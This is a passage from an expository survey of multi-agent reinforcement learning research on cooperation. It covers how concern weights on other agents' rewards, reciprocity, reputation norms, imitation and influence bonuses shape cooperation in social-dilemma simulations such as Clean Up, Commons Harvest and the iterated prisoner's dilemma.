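| Team reward | the rewards of all the others, in full |

Benevolence, the simplest form of concern, gives each of the other n − 1 agents' rewards a weight of α/(n − 1). Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, uses an angle φ to set the balance between an agent's own reward and the others' rewards, where 0° is selfish and 45° weighs the two equally. The agent's own reward also counts outside this balance, so even at 45° the others count for somewhat less than the agent itself. Team reward gives every other agent's reward a weight of 1.

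Inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed as a model of human preferences, combines concern for the worse-off with envy of the better-off. Suppose agent A has one partner, B. When A is ahead, another point for A is worth 1 − β to it and another point for B is worth β, so A's concern weight w is β/(1 − β). When A is behind, any gain for B makes A worse off, so w is negative.

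Methods that compare agents' rewards use running totals that fade over time, because agents rarely receive rewards at the same moment. An agent that ate an apple two steps ago is doing about as well as one eating now. In Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, the total shrinks by 2.5 per cent per step, so an apple that another agent eats counts again at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the apple adds 1/(1 − 0.975 × 0.99), or about 29 times its own value, to the return before weighting. A coefficient of 0.01 on the running total is therefore equivalent to a weight of about 0.29 on the other agent's reward, and the tiny coefficients common in this literature can represent substantial concern for other agents.

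### Volunteering, cleaning and restraint

Three simulated worlds come up repeatedly. In Escape Room, each agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least half of the agents pull in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing at it earns 10 points. With five agents, the best outcome has three pulling and two standing at the door, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

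Pulling in Escape Room helps the other agents but earns the puller nothing within the episode, so selfish learners stop doing it. Very little concern for the others would change this. If two agents are already pulling and two are at the door, a third puller loses 1 point and gives the others 20 in total, so a weight of 0.05 on each of their rewards is enough. Getting three agents to pull at once is harder.

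Clean Up has an orchard and a polluted river, and an agent that cleans the river can later eat some of the apples its work helps to grow. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers, so each agent has to leave apples that another may take. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which in most versions takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

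### One caring agent can be enough

In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) asked what happens when a designer controls only one of two learning agents. In one of their games, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid containing a stag and two plants. A plant is worth 1 point to the agent that reaches it. The stag is worth 5 points to each agent if they reach it together, but an agent that reaches it alone loses g points.

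Reducing the game to a single choice shows why concern helps. Let p be the chance that the partner hunts. A selfish agent should hunt if 5p − g(1 − p) is at least 1, or p is at least (1 + g)/(5 + g). With g = 5, the partner must be at least 60 per cent likely to hunt. If the agent adds its partner's reward to its own, the threshold halves, to 30 per cent in this case, because hunting also saves a hunting partner from a loss.

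Suppose both agents start by choosing at random, so p is 50 per cent. Two selfish agents gradually learn to choose the plants. If one agent is prosocial, it starts hunting, which raises its partner's chance of success above 60 per cent, and the selfish partner learns to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making one agent prosocial can make the better outcome more likely in the simple stag hunt. They also trained neural-network agents in more complicated games, including a version of the video game Pong, and found that a single prosocial agent could again lead both to cooperate.

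The selfish partner in such a pair cooperates even though its w is 0, so cooperation doesn't require concern in every agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer measured success by the payoff to the agent they controlled, and even an owner who cares only about that payoff could have a reason to make the agent prosocial. But a stag hunt is an easy case, because once one agent hunts stag, hunting stag is also the selfish choice for its partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, the selfish partner would exploit the prosocial agent by defecting.

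### Preferences that researchers chose, and preferences that evolved

Also in 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave inequity aversion to agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents averse to getting more reward than others shared the cleaning, while agents averse to getting less used the beam to punish greedy harvesters. Kevin McKee and colleagues later used social value orientation to study populations in which some agents were more prosocial than others.

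Mohamed and colleagues retrained the inequity-averse agents as a baseline in 2026, with mixed results. In Clean Up, groups of five collected an average of 964 apples per episode, against 248 for selfish learners. In Commons Harvest, groups of seven averaged −1,935, and a negative total is possible only if agents use the beam. The 95 per cent interval around that average is ±4,576, which is what one very negative run and seven runs near zero would give. So in most runs the agents probably almost stopped eating, and in one they probably fought constantly.

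Wang and colleagues evolved the preference to avoid choosing it by hand. They trained a population of 50 agents, five at a time, in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. A very small neural network turned the players' recent or expected rewards into an extra reward. They copied networks with good scores, making small random changes, while the agents learned in the ordinary way.

Whether altruism evolves depends on whose score decides which reward networks survive. Suppose each agent's network is selected by that agent's own return, and partners meet at random. An agent whose network rewards cleaning gives up time so that apples grow for all five agents to eat. An agent in the same game whose network doesn't reward cleaning therefore scores higher, and its network spreads. Evolutionary theory therefore predicts that altruism won't evolve under these conditions.

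Wang and colleagues changed the conditions in two ways. In one, they matched cooperators with each other, so that agents that clean also benefit from others' cleaning. This requires a reliable signal of who cooperates, which agents in such games don't normally have. In the other, they gave all five players in an episode the same reward network. They selected this network by the group's total return and the rest of each agent by its individual return. They report that the second method resolved the dilemmas without a hand-designed preference.

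This is some evidence that useful social motives can arise without a designer specifying them. It is weaker evidence that concern for others arises from self-interest, because Wang and colleagues selected the networks for the group's total reward, so the reward was still shared, but in evolution rather than in learning.

### How much self-interest agents can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tried equal-sharing contracts in simulated worlds, where only training can show how much sharing is enough. Each of the n agents keeps a share s of its own reward. Relative to its own reward, each other agent's reward then has a weight of

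w = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1))

At s = 1/n this is 1, a team reward. Willis and colleagues first trained groups with no sharing, so that the agents had learned selfish habits, and then lowered s in steps. They took the self-interest level to be the highest s at which the group did about as well as it ever did. Starting from selfish habits makes the test demanding, since agents have to escape a bad equilibrium and not just avoid one. These are the average group totals for seven agents over five training runs:

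| Share kept (s) | Weight on each other agent (w) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. These levels correspond to concern weights of roughly 0.33 to 0.4 for Commons Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 for Clean Up, so Yoshida and Man's coupling of 0.5 would be enough in both. The Clean Up figure depends on a statistical choice. The total at s = 0.29 was lower than the best total with a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1. The more usual cut-off of 0.05 would have put the threshold at a weight of 0.4 or less. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned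 to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly.

The training runs without reward sharing are just as informative about whether concern is necessary. Willis and colleagues began with one agent and gradually added the others. In Commons Harvest, selfish groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, and the collapse occurred only with five to seven. An agent that takes an apple gets the whole apple but bears only its share of the lost regrowth. In a small group, that share is large enough that restraint is in the agent's own interest, even without reward sharing (w = 0).

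Selfish agents also did some cleaning in Clean Up. In one recorded group, three players cleaned at the start, left to eat when apples appeared, and returned to the river when the apples ran out. This cooperation was limited, and the group did worse than it did with sharing.

In a third world, Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Selfish agents trained in gradually growing groups learned to eat green ones, because others then ate more green ones too and everyone benefited. Sharing rewards brought no improvement. Selfish agents trained in a full group from the start ate almost nothing but red ones and earned less.

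Selfish agents had a reason to eat green mushrooms, but those agents failed because the benefit came too late for the algorithm to connect it to the choice. Anyone who had tried only the standard training would have wrongly concluded that the agents needed concern for each other's welfare. Willis and colleagues point out that the mushroom world isn't a true social dilemma, although its design makes it look like one, because cooperating there generally benefits the agent that does it.

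### Judging others by one's own rewards

All these methods give an agent the other agents' true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues' agents instead estimate these rewards by applying what they have learned about their own rewards to what they see others do. Each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moments, because an agent that spends all its time cleaning would otherwise forget how much reward apples give.

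An agent can use the estimate in two ways. The first is to include it in the reward, as in the formulas above. The second is to leave the reward unchanged and adjust how strongly the agent reinforces each action, so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions after which the others did better than expected. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method on three training runs and tested it on eight new ones. The table gives the group's average total, with the poorest agent's return in brackets. For estimated rewards, benevolence adjusts the reinforcement and inequity aversion changes the reward.

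| | Escape Room (5 agents) | Clean Up (5 agents) | Commons Harvest (7 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Benevolence, estimated rewards | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

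In Escape Room, estimates worked about as well as true rewards. In every group size tested, from two agents to twelve, at least one version reached the best possible total. But with five agents or more, only two or three of the 16 versions came within 10 per cent of it.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. Agents that strongly dislike being better off respond by not eating. Mohamed and colleagues corrected this with a look-ahead, which adds what the observer would expect to earn from the other agent's position. The look-ahead roughly doubled the harvest of inequity-averse agents using estimates, so it probably explains the advantage better than the estimates do.

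The results were weaker in Commons Harvest. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards collected about twice as many apples as selfish ones and ate them four times as late on average, but agents with true rewards collected more than those with estimates. The estimates were poor here, partly because the 50-point penalty for being hit dominated what the agents learned to predict.

A control casts further doubt on the Commons Harvest gain. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about anyone else. These agents collected 302 ± 64 apples, compared with 416 ± 86 for benevolent agents with estimates, so the two ranges overlap. Some of the apparent benefit of concern may therefore come from changing the scale of the reward.

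The fairest comparison of true and estimated rewards is between benevolent agents that add one or the other to their own reward in the same way. In Clean Up, these agents collected 1,530 apples with true rewards and 1,512 with estimates, and the poorest agent got nothing in either case. When Mohamed and colleagues instead used the estimates to change how strongly agents reinforced their actions, the total fell to 1,286 and the poorest agent got 83. How agents use the rewards in learning therefore seems to matter more than whether the rewards are true or estimated, at least when the agents all want the same thing.

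### When agents want different things or see less

Mohamed and colleagues tested estimated rewards among agents with different tastes by making an apple in Clean Up worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. Groups using estimated rewards still cooperated, and their poorest agent scored much higher than in groups using true rewards, with 101 rather than 1 under benevolence and 224 rather than 117 under inequity aversion.

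The test was too easy for this result to be reassuring. Even the agents that knew the true values didn't act on them. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they ended up with twice the return. Misjudging another agent's tastes did no harm because the agents wouldn't have used the correct information anyway. The tastes also differed only in strength. A harder test would include agents that gain nothing from apples and need something else.

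Restricting each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window of the map caused more trouble. Inequity-averse agents that used reward estimates collected no apples in Clean Up. The look-ahead caused this failure, because each agent now had to value positions from which it had never seen the map. The estimates themselves remained accurate, with a correlation above 0.98 with the true rewards, and even agents given the true rewards stopped harvesting when Mohamed and colleagues added the look-ahead. Benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust their learning still collected about 1,280 apples.

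### What concern costs, and who pays

The bracketed figures in the table show inequality that the group total hides. In the most productive Clean Up groups, the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing for the whole run. A benevolent agent gives weight to the sum of the others' rewards, however they are divided, so a group of eaters and cleaners is ideal by its standard.

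In Commons Harvest, the benevolent agents with true rewards left about 560 of their 657 apples to a single agent. This may be because most agents could best increase the total by letting one agent do the harvesting. In Willis and colleagues' version, a lone agent collected more than any group did.

What agents care about can matter as much as how strongly they care. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with estimates shared the work much more evenly. The two poorest agents did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split, and the group collected only about 12 per cent less than the most productive group.

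A contract to share rewards and a weight on others' welfare can produce the same training signal but leave a cleaner with very different rewards. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, one agent trained with shared rewards became a full-time cleaner. If each of the seven agents keeps a quarter of what it earns and the rest is split equally among the others, such a cleaner receives an eighth of every apple the other six eat. If those six eat equally, the cleaner ends up with 12.5 per cent of the total and each eater with 14.6 per cent. If the agents instead value each other's welfare without transferring any rewards, the cleaner's training still counts the others' apples as good, but the cleaner gets none.

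In Escape Room, the same problem is unavoidable within an episode, because someone has to lose points to pull the lever. In every version that solved the game, the same three agents took the loss every time. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes and give less weight to its own gains when it had been ahead. With five inequity-averse agents, the poorest went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining 1.27, but the total fell from 17 to about 13.

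The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent now pulled at the first step about 35 per cent of the time, and exactly three pulled together in 18 per cent of episodes, as they would if they chose independently. Better information about who had pulled before barely helped. The agents needed a way to agree on whose turn it was, and more concern for each other doesn't provide one.

Exploitation is a more familiar problem. When Willis and colleagues mixed trained cooperators with trained defectors in Commons Harvest, an agent always earned more by defecting, however many of the others cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with w above 2/3 keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, and earns nothing. Inequity aversion offers some protection. With β just above 0.4, an agent prefers 3 each to taking 5 while its partner gets 0, but it still defects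 against a defector. However, two such agents can get stuck defecting against each other.

Another way to limit exploitation is to let generosity vary. In LASE, a method Mohamed and colleagues describe briefly, an agent gives away part of its reward and decides how much by taking the other agent's perspective. If it gives less when a partner takes advantage, the partner gains less from exploiting it. But generosity that depends on the partner's behavior is close to reciprocity, and a purely selfish agent might have reason to give in the same way.

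Concern for others can also make learning harder. With a team reward, an agent's reward rises whenever anyone in the group does well, so it can't easily tell which of its actions helped. It may learn to do very little, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues got better results when agents kept as much self-interest as cooperation allowed than when agents had a full team reward. They suggest that giving more weight to an agent's own reward makes the learning signal clearer, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

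Mohamed and colleagues found a similar limit in Escape Room. Their benevolent agents that adjusted their learning averaged over all the others, so any one action had less effect as the group grew. They reached at least two thirds of the best total in groups of up to ten agents but none of it in groups of twelve.

### Working out the weight from behaviour

An observer has to infer a finished agent's concern weight from its behaviour. A cook who keeps handing onions to a colleague may want the colleague to do well or may just like handing over onions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, used it to estimate both what each agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to others.

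Villin and Dimitrakakis model benevolence as a weight on others' welfare, which is negative for agents that want others to do badly. Watching an agent in one fixed group is generally not enough to tell whether it cares about the others or just likes the actions that help them, so the same agent has to be watched with different partners. A cook who likes handing over onions will do so for anyone, while a cook who cares about their colleagues will adapt to what each one wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that the weights can be recovered exactly if each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough. The proof assumes a particular kind of equilibrium, in which agents mostly choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes.

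In randomly generated three-player games, their main method estimated the weight with an error of 0.024, where random guessing would score 1. With the same amount of data from a single group, the error was 0.352. They also simulated a kitchen with three mildly antisocial cooks, working two at a time, and used the inferred tastes to build an artificial partner with any chosen weight, which behaved almost exactly like one built from the true rewards. A rival method that used data from only one group did not separate tastes from concern for others, and raising its partner's altruism setting sometimes left the cook worse off.

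The weight an agent gives to others' welfare can therefore be inferred from its behaviour, at least when it has such a weight. All the agents in these tests were simulations that followed the model, which also assumes that agents know what the others want and that each gives the same weight to everyone it meets. An agent that helps only those who have helped it has no such weight, and its behaviour depends on past events that the model may leave out. Adding agents of this kind to the observed groups would show whether the method can tell them apart from agents that care about others.

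## Simulations in which self-interested agents learn to cooperate

If agents that only return favours can learn to cooperate, cooperation doesn't require concern for others' welfare. In theory, repeating a game makes such cooperation stable, but in many early experiments selfish agents learned to defect. In later simulations, selfish agents have learned to cooperate in several ways, some of which depend heavily on favourable conditions.

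### Q-learners that stop defecting

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, which estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the agent adjusts the number for the action it just took:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

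Suppose the old estimate is 7, the agent earns 2, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 7. With a discount factor γ of 0.6, the experience gives a value of 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls a tenth of the way towards that, to 6.92. The formula includes only the agent's own reward, so w is 0.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two Q-learners can move from always defecting to stable cooperation. Their experiments use a version of the game in which two players each have 2 dollars to keep (defection) or invest (cooperation). A shared pool multiplies investments by 1.8 and splits the result equally. If both invest, each gets 3.6, and if neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, that player gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8.

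The agents remember only the previous round. They learn a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats the last move if its payoff was high (3.6 or 3.8) and switches if it was low (1.8 or 2). Two Pavlov players therefore cooperate whenever they made the same move in the last round. If one of them defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2 immediately but loses 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 in the next round, so defecting lowers its total discounted payoff if the discount factor γ is above 0.2/1.6 = 0.125.

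The example below shows how the agents learn to cooperate. Its starting estimates are invented but meet the conditions of the proof. The step size is 0.1, γ is 0.6, and neither agent explores.

| Situation and action | Start | After 17 rounds | After 23 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected: defect again | 7 | just under 6 | just under 6 | just under 6 |
| Both defected: cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
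| Both cooperated: defect | 8 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Both cooperated: cooperate again | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

Both agents defect at first because they estimate the value of defecting at 7 and of cooperating at 6. But permanent defection is worth only 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so the estimate for defecting falls every round. The estimate for cooperating stays at 6 because the agents haven't tried it. After 17 rounds, the estimate for defecting is below 6, and both agents cooperate.

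In the next round the agents defect again, because they estimate that defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 8 and cooperating again is worth 7.5. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Under this pattern, defecting after cooperation is worth only 6.5, so their estimate for it falls, and six rounds later it is below 7.5. From then on the agents cooperate every round, and their estimate for continuing to cooperate rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9.

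Whether the agents learn Pavlov depends on their starting estimates. With these payoffs, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection has to start between 5 and 6.5, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 6.5 and 9. If the first starts below 5, the estimate for defecting never falls low enough for the agents to try cooperating. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, breaking any of the conditions kept the agents from reaching Pavlov. A programmer can set these values directly in a table but not in a neural network, so the researchers suggest training a network against a random player first. Networks prepared this way also learned Pavlov.

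Exploration weakens the guarantee. If the exploration rate and step size are small enough, the agents reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern with high probability. At an exploration rate of 20 per cent, none of the simulated pairs cooperated.

The proof also requires self-play, meaning that both agents use the same table. They start to cooperate at the same time, so there is never a period in which one cooperates and the other exploits it. This removes one of the main obstacles to cooperation without making either agent concerned for the other. In 2023, Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn simulated agents with separate tables. According to Bertrand and colleagues, those agents kept changing strategy but played Pavlov most of the time.

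Pavlov also can't sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting is worthwhile at any discount factor γ below 1. Selfish agents could still cooperate in that game if the punishment lasted longer, but this proof doesn't show that they would learn to.

### Cooperation that rests on an error

Q-learners can cooperate even without memory. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied the same investment game with agents that store only an estimated value for cooperating and another for defecting. They can't punish a defector because they have no record of the previous round. Defecting also earns an agent 0.2 more, whatever its partner does. Yet in simulations they cooperated most of the time, with short bursts of defection.

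This happens because each agent updates its estimate only for the action it takes. Suppose that Alice and Bob are both cooperating. Now and then Alice tries defecting and gets 3.8 instead of 3.6, so her estimate for defecting slowly rises until she prefers it. Bob's cooperation now earns him 1.8, his estimate for it drops quickly, and he defects too. Both now earn 2, which pulls down their estimates for defecting. But they rarely try cooperating during this phase, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when the other was cooperating too, and stay above the 1.8 they would get by cooperating with a defector. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

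Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Each agent experiments independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. For agents that start with identical estimates and make very small updates, they proved that cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g),

where g is the number that multiplies the pool. At g = 1.8 the limit is about 67 per cent, far above the 10 per cent or less that researchers normally use. At 10 per cent exploration, their formula makes cooperation the preferred action about 99 per cent of the time. At g = 1.2 the limit falls to 18 per cent. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection.

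Better learning ends this kind of cooperation. If the agents also work out what the other action would have earned in each round, and update both estimates equally fast, they learn to defect. By contrast, once Bertrand and colleagues' agents have reached Pavlov, neither could do better by changing its strategy. Both results show cooperation at w = 0, but only Pavlov would last if an agent understood the game. Both papers call the behaviour collusion because they are concerned with pricing software, which would cooperate at customers' expense.

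### Learning to influence a learner

When an agent adapts to its partner, the partner has a reason to influence it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this incentive to train selfish agents to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and its partner loses 1.

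Each agent is a sequence model, a neural network that reads the whole history of the game before choosing a move. It plays half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which has a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it faces. Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other with both.

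To find out why, they trained agents in stages. Agents trained against only the fixed strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy and switch to the most profitable reply within a single game. Their weights don't change during the game, so they adapt only by reading its history.

They then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose an extorter always defects when its partner defects, but cooperates 70 per cent of the time when its partner cooperates. A partner that always defects gets 0. One that always cooperates gets 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so an adaptive partner will cooperate. The extorter then gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. In the experiment, the new agent averaged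 about 1.25 with one algorithm and 0.9 with the other.

In the final experiment, two extorters trained against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both ended up cooperating. With one of the algorithms, though, some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents had no reason to become adaptive and learned to defect. The agents also learned to defect when told at the start of each game what kind of partner they had. Because they no longer needed to work this out from the partner's moves, the partner couldn't influence them in the same way.

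This last result seems at odds with Hughes and colleagues' finding that people cooperate more when they can tell who is who, but the two studies gave players different information. Hughes's participants saw how much each player had recently contributed, which gave everyone a reason to contribute. Weis and colleagues' agents received a label that their own behaviour couldn't change, so it gave them no reason to behave better.

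### Reputations among strangers

All the agents described so far respond to what a partner has done to them. In a large population, two agents may never meet twice, in which case direct reciprocity can't work. Reputation can take its place if each agent sees how its partner has treated others.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports early results from a doctoral project on this. In the simulation, 500 Q-learners meet in random pairs and play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each sees its own reputation and its partner's, which are either good or bad. A central system updates reputations after every round according to a social norm. The choice of norm decided the outcome:

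| Norm | What earns a good reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | the same, or cooperating with a bad partner | cooperation |
| Image Score | cooperating with anyone | defection |
| Shunning | cooperating with a good partner | defection |

The two norms that led to cooperation let an agent defect against a partner with a bad reputation without damaging its own. Under Image Score, by contrast, an agent that punishes a defector by refusing to help damages its own reputation. Under Shunning, any agent that meets a partner with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever it does, so bad reputations spread.

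When others follow the Stern Judging norm, a selfish agent that defects against a good partner avoids the cost of helping now, but its next partner will refuse to help it. The agent can restore its reputation by cooperating in that next round, so it loses only one round of help. It therefore does better by cooperating if the discount factor γ times the benefit of being helped is greater than the cost of helping. If the benefit is twice the cost, γ has to be above 0.5. No agent needs to give any weight to another's welfare or expect to meet the same partner again.

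The difficulty is getting enough agents to follow the norm. Chiva Gil found that once the number of agents who treated good and bad partners differently passed a tipping point, the whole population moved quickly to cooperation. The Stern Judging norm required fewer such agents than Simple Standing. Some versions of Q-learning reached the tipping point much more often than others, which may explain why earlier studies were more pessimistic about reputation among learning agents.

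The agents in Hughes and colleagues' Clean Up study are a less pure example because their reward includes a reputation term. This term penalizes an agent about 15 times as heavily for contributing less than the group's average as for contributing more by the same amount. By the end of training, these penalties were small compared with the reward from apples, so Hughes and colleagues think they mainly nudged the agents into discovering that cleaning is useful. The agents cleaned much less when the record of contributions was scrambled, as people did when they were anonymous.

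Both the agents and the people also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, and the others can see from this that someone needs to clean.

### Copying moves and matching niceness

Copying others helps spread cooperation only if it is quick enough to affect the partner being copied. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* by training two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" pursue only their own reward, while "imitators" also have a built-in reward for being as nice to others as the innovator is.

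An imitator measures niceness by how much each of the innovator's actions changes the imitator's own expected return. Picking up a coin that belongs to the imitator, for instance, counts as negative. The imitator applies the same measure to its own actions and loses reward in proportion to the squared difference:

penalty = (own recent niceness − innovator's recent niceness)²

If the innovator's score is −2 and the imitator's is 0, the penalty is 4, and the imitator can reduce it by becoming nastier. The imitator is penalized as much for being too nice as for being too nasty. So the formula involves effects on welfare but gives the partner's welfare no positive weight.

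In Clean Up, four imitators and one innovator cleaned the river and harvested far more than five selfish agents did. When the innovator went to clean, several imitators joined it. The innovator learned to lead in this way from its selfish reward alone, because it benefited from all the cleaning that followed its own. In Commons Harvest, groups with imitators first overharvested, then learned restraint as the imitators began to match the innovator.

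Eccles and colleagues then tested which parts of the design were necessary. Imitators that only copied the innovator's general habits did no better than selfish agents. This copying happens over many games, so the innovator gets no response during the current one. Imitators rewarded for matching niceness but not for copying habits often succeeded, though less consistently.

They also took an innovator that had learned to clean, put several copies of it together without imitators, and let them continue learning. The copies soon cleaned less and earned less. An agent that helps others to get help in return would behave this way once that help stopped, which confirms that the innovator had not come to value the others' welfare for its own sake.

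Unlike Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent, an imitator responds to bad treatment in kind, but a designer still has to build that response in. Only the innovators learned to cooperate from self-interest alone.

### A reward for being influential

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) helped agents cooperate by giving them an even less obviously social motive, a bonus for affecting what other agents do. After acting, an agent estimates how its partner would have responded to each of the other actions it could have taken. The bonus measures how far the partner's actual action probabilities differ from the average over those alternatives.

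Suppose a partner goes left with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if it stays still. If the agent is equally likely to do either, the partner goes left half the time on average. When the agent moves, its bonus is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bonus is zero if the partner ignores the agent, and it doesn't depend on whether the partner is better or worse off.

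Groups with this bonus collected more apples in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest than ordinary selfish agents. They also did better than agents that could see everyone's actions but got no bonus, so observation alone didn't account for the improvement. A recording from Clean Up suggests how the bonus helped. One influential agent moved only when going after an apple. Other agents could therefore tell from its movement that an apple was outside their view, and they changed course.

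The influence was useful here because the other agents were free to ignore it and would respond only if they benefited. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in harmful ways. It could block their path or threaten them, for example. They argue that the problem disappears if the agent can earn the bonus only by sending messages, because a listener pursuing its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. This seems too optimistic, because a message can help a listener avoid an attack that the sender has threatened, and the sender would still earn the bonus.

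### Whether concern is more reliable

A defender of Yoshida and Man could accept all these cases but argue that cooperation without concern is fragile because it depends on responsive partners, accurate records and a future long enough to matter. An agent that cares about its partner should need none of these. This argument is partly right, but concern also has weaknesses.

An agent that follows a fixed Pavlov strategy does badly against a new partner that always defects, because it cooperates every other round. In the investment game, it averages 1.9 to its partner's 2.9. Weis and colleagues' agents should do better, as they train against a wide range of strategies and adjust during the game. But they adjust toward whatever gives them the highest payoff, and against a partner that always cooperates, that means defecting every time. Early in training, they defected heavily against fixed partners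 that didn't punish them.

Concern does not protect against such an agent. In Weis and colleagues' game, an agent with w above 1/2 would keep cooperating and lose 1 point per round while its selfish partner gained 2. Eccles and colleagues make the same criticism of groups trained on a shared reward but don't test it. A caring agent is a more dependable partner, but whether cooperation is mutual still depends on the other agent.

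Bertrand and colleagues' proof and Weis and colleagues' experiments involve only two agents. In a larger group, it is harder to punish one agent without hurting the others, because an agent that stops cleaning the river hurts everyone who eats the apples. Eccles and colleagues avoided this problem by having all four imitators follow a single innovator. Chiva Gil's agents could respond to each partner separately, which is why reputation worked with 500 of them. Concern for others doesn't automatically work in large groups either, as some of Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents showed in Escape Room.

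Concern for others has an advantage when defection goes unseen, because an agent that wants others to do well has the same reason to clean a river whether or not anyone is watching. Hughes and colleagues expect that anonymity would not affect agents with a preference about how rewards are distributed, since that preference doesn't depend on who did what. Reputation fails if nobody records the defection. In Chiva Gil's simulation, a central system records everything perfectly, but Chiva Gil plans to replace it with gossip between agents, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

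*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of encouraging cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma before and after multiplying all the payoffs. Agents that learned to give each other incentives cooperated at the original scale but not at the new one. Inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate at either scale.

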